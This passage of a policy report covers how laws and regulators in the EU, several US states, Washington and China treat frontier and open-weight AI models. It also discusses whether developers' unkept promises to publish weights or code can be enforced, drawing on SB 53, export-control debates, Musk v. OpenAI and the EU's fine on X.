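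The Commission can also request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, but this doesn't make the code public. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). The dates and duties for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and those for Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

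| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

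California and New York define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company could therefore publish a powerful model's weights without having to publish a safety framework.

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year and publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a pledge quietly. A developer must also report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must explain what kind of information they removed and why.

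Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after launch. Under this rule, a card like that would be late from the first day if the model was large enough to be covered. Google might argue that the model was labeled "experimental" and that SB 53 doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment. That would be hard to argue for a model that anyone could use for free.

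SB 53 also gives some voluntary promises legal force. A large developer has to comply with its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company writes in its framework that it will publish test results within 30 days of a launch, missing that deadline could be unlawful. SB 53 probably doesn't apply to the same promise made by an executive on X.

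### Washington's debate over open weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of publishing then outweighed the risks. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law against two closed models. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The same order would have had little effect on weights people had already downloaded.

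Officials had also considered limits on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department circulated draft rules in summer 2025, based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains. Another proposal would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation blocked these plans, but some of them later left the White House.

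On 14 July 2026, a senior official did not rule out new measures, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Two days later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models at a much lower price. The release sent the debate "into overdrive", according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating what to do. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese developers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

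These measures would have had different effects. The Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, restricts what American companies can export to a listed firm. Listing Moonshot would have made it harder for the company to buy American technology, but wouldn't in itself have stopped Americans from downloading Kimi K3. A ban on cloud companies hosting the model could have affected everyone who uses it through an American service.

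Technology companies objected quickly. *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) reported on 24 July that more than 20 had signed an open letter. In the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), they argued that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that most signatories had business interests in open models. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them.

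Anthropic also opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). This is more surprising because Anthropic sells closed models and had accused Moonshot of copying Claude. But it could oppose a blanket ban and still support narrower measures.

The administration took a similar position. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that it defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's technology. In early August, the administration left open models out of its new framework for voluntary government testing. It told leading American companies that this exclusion covered their Chinese competitors' open-weight models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*.

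Trump's AI framework leaves out models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen partly because it relies on developers' cooperation. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Just Security proposed making access to the American market conditional on safety tests for every model, open or closed.

Mozilla concluded in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". That is true of a general ban, but The Decoder reported that the White House still preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. It describes a narrower response that combined limits on government purchases, support for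 American open models and technical defences. In one such defence, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning.

### Proposed federal laws and free speech

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

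| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harm |

For open-weight models, the government would have to use its blocking power before the release.

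Requiring approval to publish weights could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. In 1999 a federal appeals panel decided in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that an encryption program's source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

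Source code is an imperfect comparison for weights. Programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Researchers do, however, publish weights so that others can study them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects weights, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

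### China's position on open releases

China has started to oversee the export of AI technology without stopping its companies from publishing weights. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a list of exports that are banned or require permission. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies had to start registering certain transfers that day, while the ministries took comments on the rest of the proposal until 15 November.

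Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The draft also sets numerical thresholds for large models, which Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) lists as more than 10^26 training calculations, more than 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Stan cites a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

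Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, so both are above the second limit. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the weights their developers have released would be exempt. According to the post, new open-source releases would be licensed automatically, with "immediate reporting and export". Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and APIs, because China wouldn't count that as exporting the technology.

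The same account named DeepSeek and MiniMax as the first two companies to complete registration. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and upcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The account didn't name Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Outsiders can't tell from that release whether Moonshot had also registered.

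The proposal therefore favours open releases, but it gives the government a record of them and a way to stop some. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. Whether a Chinese developer can keep a promise to publish its next model now depends more on the government's continued support.

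### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. This test is easier to apply to a claim about what a product does today than to a promise about next year, because plans can change for honest reasons.

California law treats a promise as fraud if the person making it never intended to keep it. But in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held that failing to keep a promise isn't enough to prove that the person never intended to. Someone accusing Musk of fraud over Grok 3 would need other evidence, such as an internal message showing that he had already decided not to release the weights when he promised to.

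Suing for breach of contract would also be hard, since a contract normally requires each side to give something. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if it was clear and someone reasonably relied on it and lost money. Suppose a startup spent $200,000 on servers in January 2026 to run Grok 3. The startup would have to show that "about 6 months" was definite enough to plan around and that relying on a social media post was reasonable. It would also have to explain why it couldn't reduce its loss by running another open-weight model on the same servers.

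False claims about existing products carry more legal risk than missed promises. In *Neo4j v. PureThink* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld an order against companies that had advertised a database program as "free and open source" after removing a restriction from its licence without the right to do so. The ruling depended on that particular licence, so calling an open-weight model open source isn't necessarily illegal, but a court can at least compare the claim with the model's licence. SpaceXAI had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code when the product was uploading entire repositories. A regulator could test that claim without guessing what anyone intended.

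European consumer law similarly distinguishes goals from commitments. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it advertises as binding, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the failure is likely to affect a consumer's decision. "We aim to be open" would fail this test, but a clause requiring the company to publish a safety report by a certain date might pass.

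### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was initially about openness. OpenAI had said in its 2015 founding document that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In February 2024, Musk sued in a California state court, arguing that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement by keeping GPT-4 closed.

OpenAI responded by publishing old emails. In one from 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building advanced AI. Musk replied, "Yup." The exchange weakened Musk's claim that OpenAI had deceived him about openness, but it didn't settle what the company owed the public.

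Musk withdrew the case in June 2024 and brought a new one in federal court that August. By the trial in spring 2026, the dispute was mainly about whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity's assets by building a for-profit business. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to publish its models. Musk might have struggled to prove such a duty even if he had sued in time, because "seek to" and "when applicable" leave a lot to the company's judgment. A promise to publish a named model's weights by a set date would have been a much better test.

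### The EU's decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about whether X had verified an account, that its public record of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data.

The decision did not cover X's feed-ranking code. About five weeks after it, Musk promised to publish updates every four weeks, so the fine can't have been a penalty for missing them. The finding about advertisements did not concern the advertising code he promised, either. The law requires X to let people look up which advertisements it has shown and who paid for them, but not to publish the code that selected them.

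In January 2026, the Commission extended a separate investigation of X's recommendation system to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok. Under the Digital Services Act, X has to explain the main factors behind its recommendations in plain language and offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling them. X could meet both requirements without publishing any code, and publishing all of its code wouldn't excuse it from providing a clear explanation.

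The Commission can turn a platform's promise into a legal duty if the platform offers it to resolve an investigation. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to improve its advertising record. If X had offered its four-week schedule as a binding commitment and the Commission had accepted it, each missed update could have led to a fine.

### Why missed dates rarely lead to legal action

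Most people who were waiting for the weights of Grok 3 or Muse Spark 1.2 hadn't paid for them. They lost an opportunity, which is hard to value, and many could use another open model instead. Few would spend money on a lawsuit to recover so little. Investors such as those who put $2 billion into Reflection AI have more at stake, but they can negotiate their own terms or press the company privately.

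Court cases are also slow. More than two years passed between Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI and the jury's verdict. Even Reflection AI's model was only 199 days late, so a user who sued on the first day it was late would probably have had the weights long before a judgment.

If a company never releases a model it promised, a court could award money but would probably hesitate to order publication. The company might argue that the model is unsafe, and winning an appeal would help it little once the weights were public. Regulators also have limited staff and more urgent cases, such as products that have exposed private data or cost people money.

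Customers who need the code or weights can pay for a firmer promise. Software buyers sometimes use an escrow agreement, in which an independent company holds a copy of the code and gives it to the buyer if the supplier fails to meet certain conditions. This could also work for model weights, with a fixed release date as the condition. However, it would mainly protect the customers who signed the agreement, and the developer would have to give the files to the independent company before the release date.

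Stronger penalties for broken promises could lead developers to make fewer promises. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write that they "may consider" an action instead of promising to take it. A law can avoid this problem by requiring every covered developer to publish the same document by the same deadline, as SB 53 does with its reports on new models.
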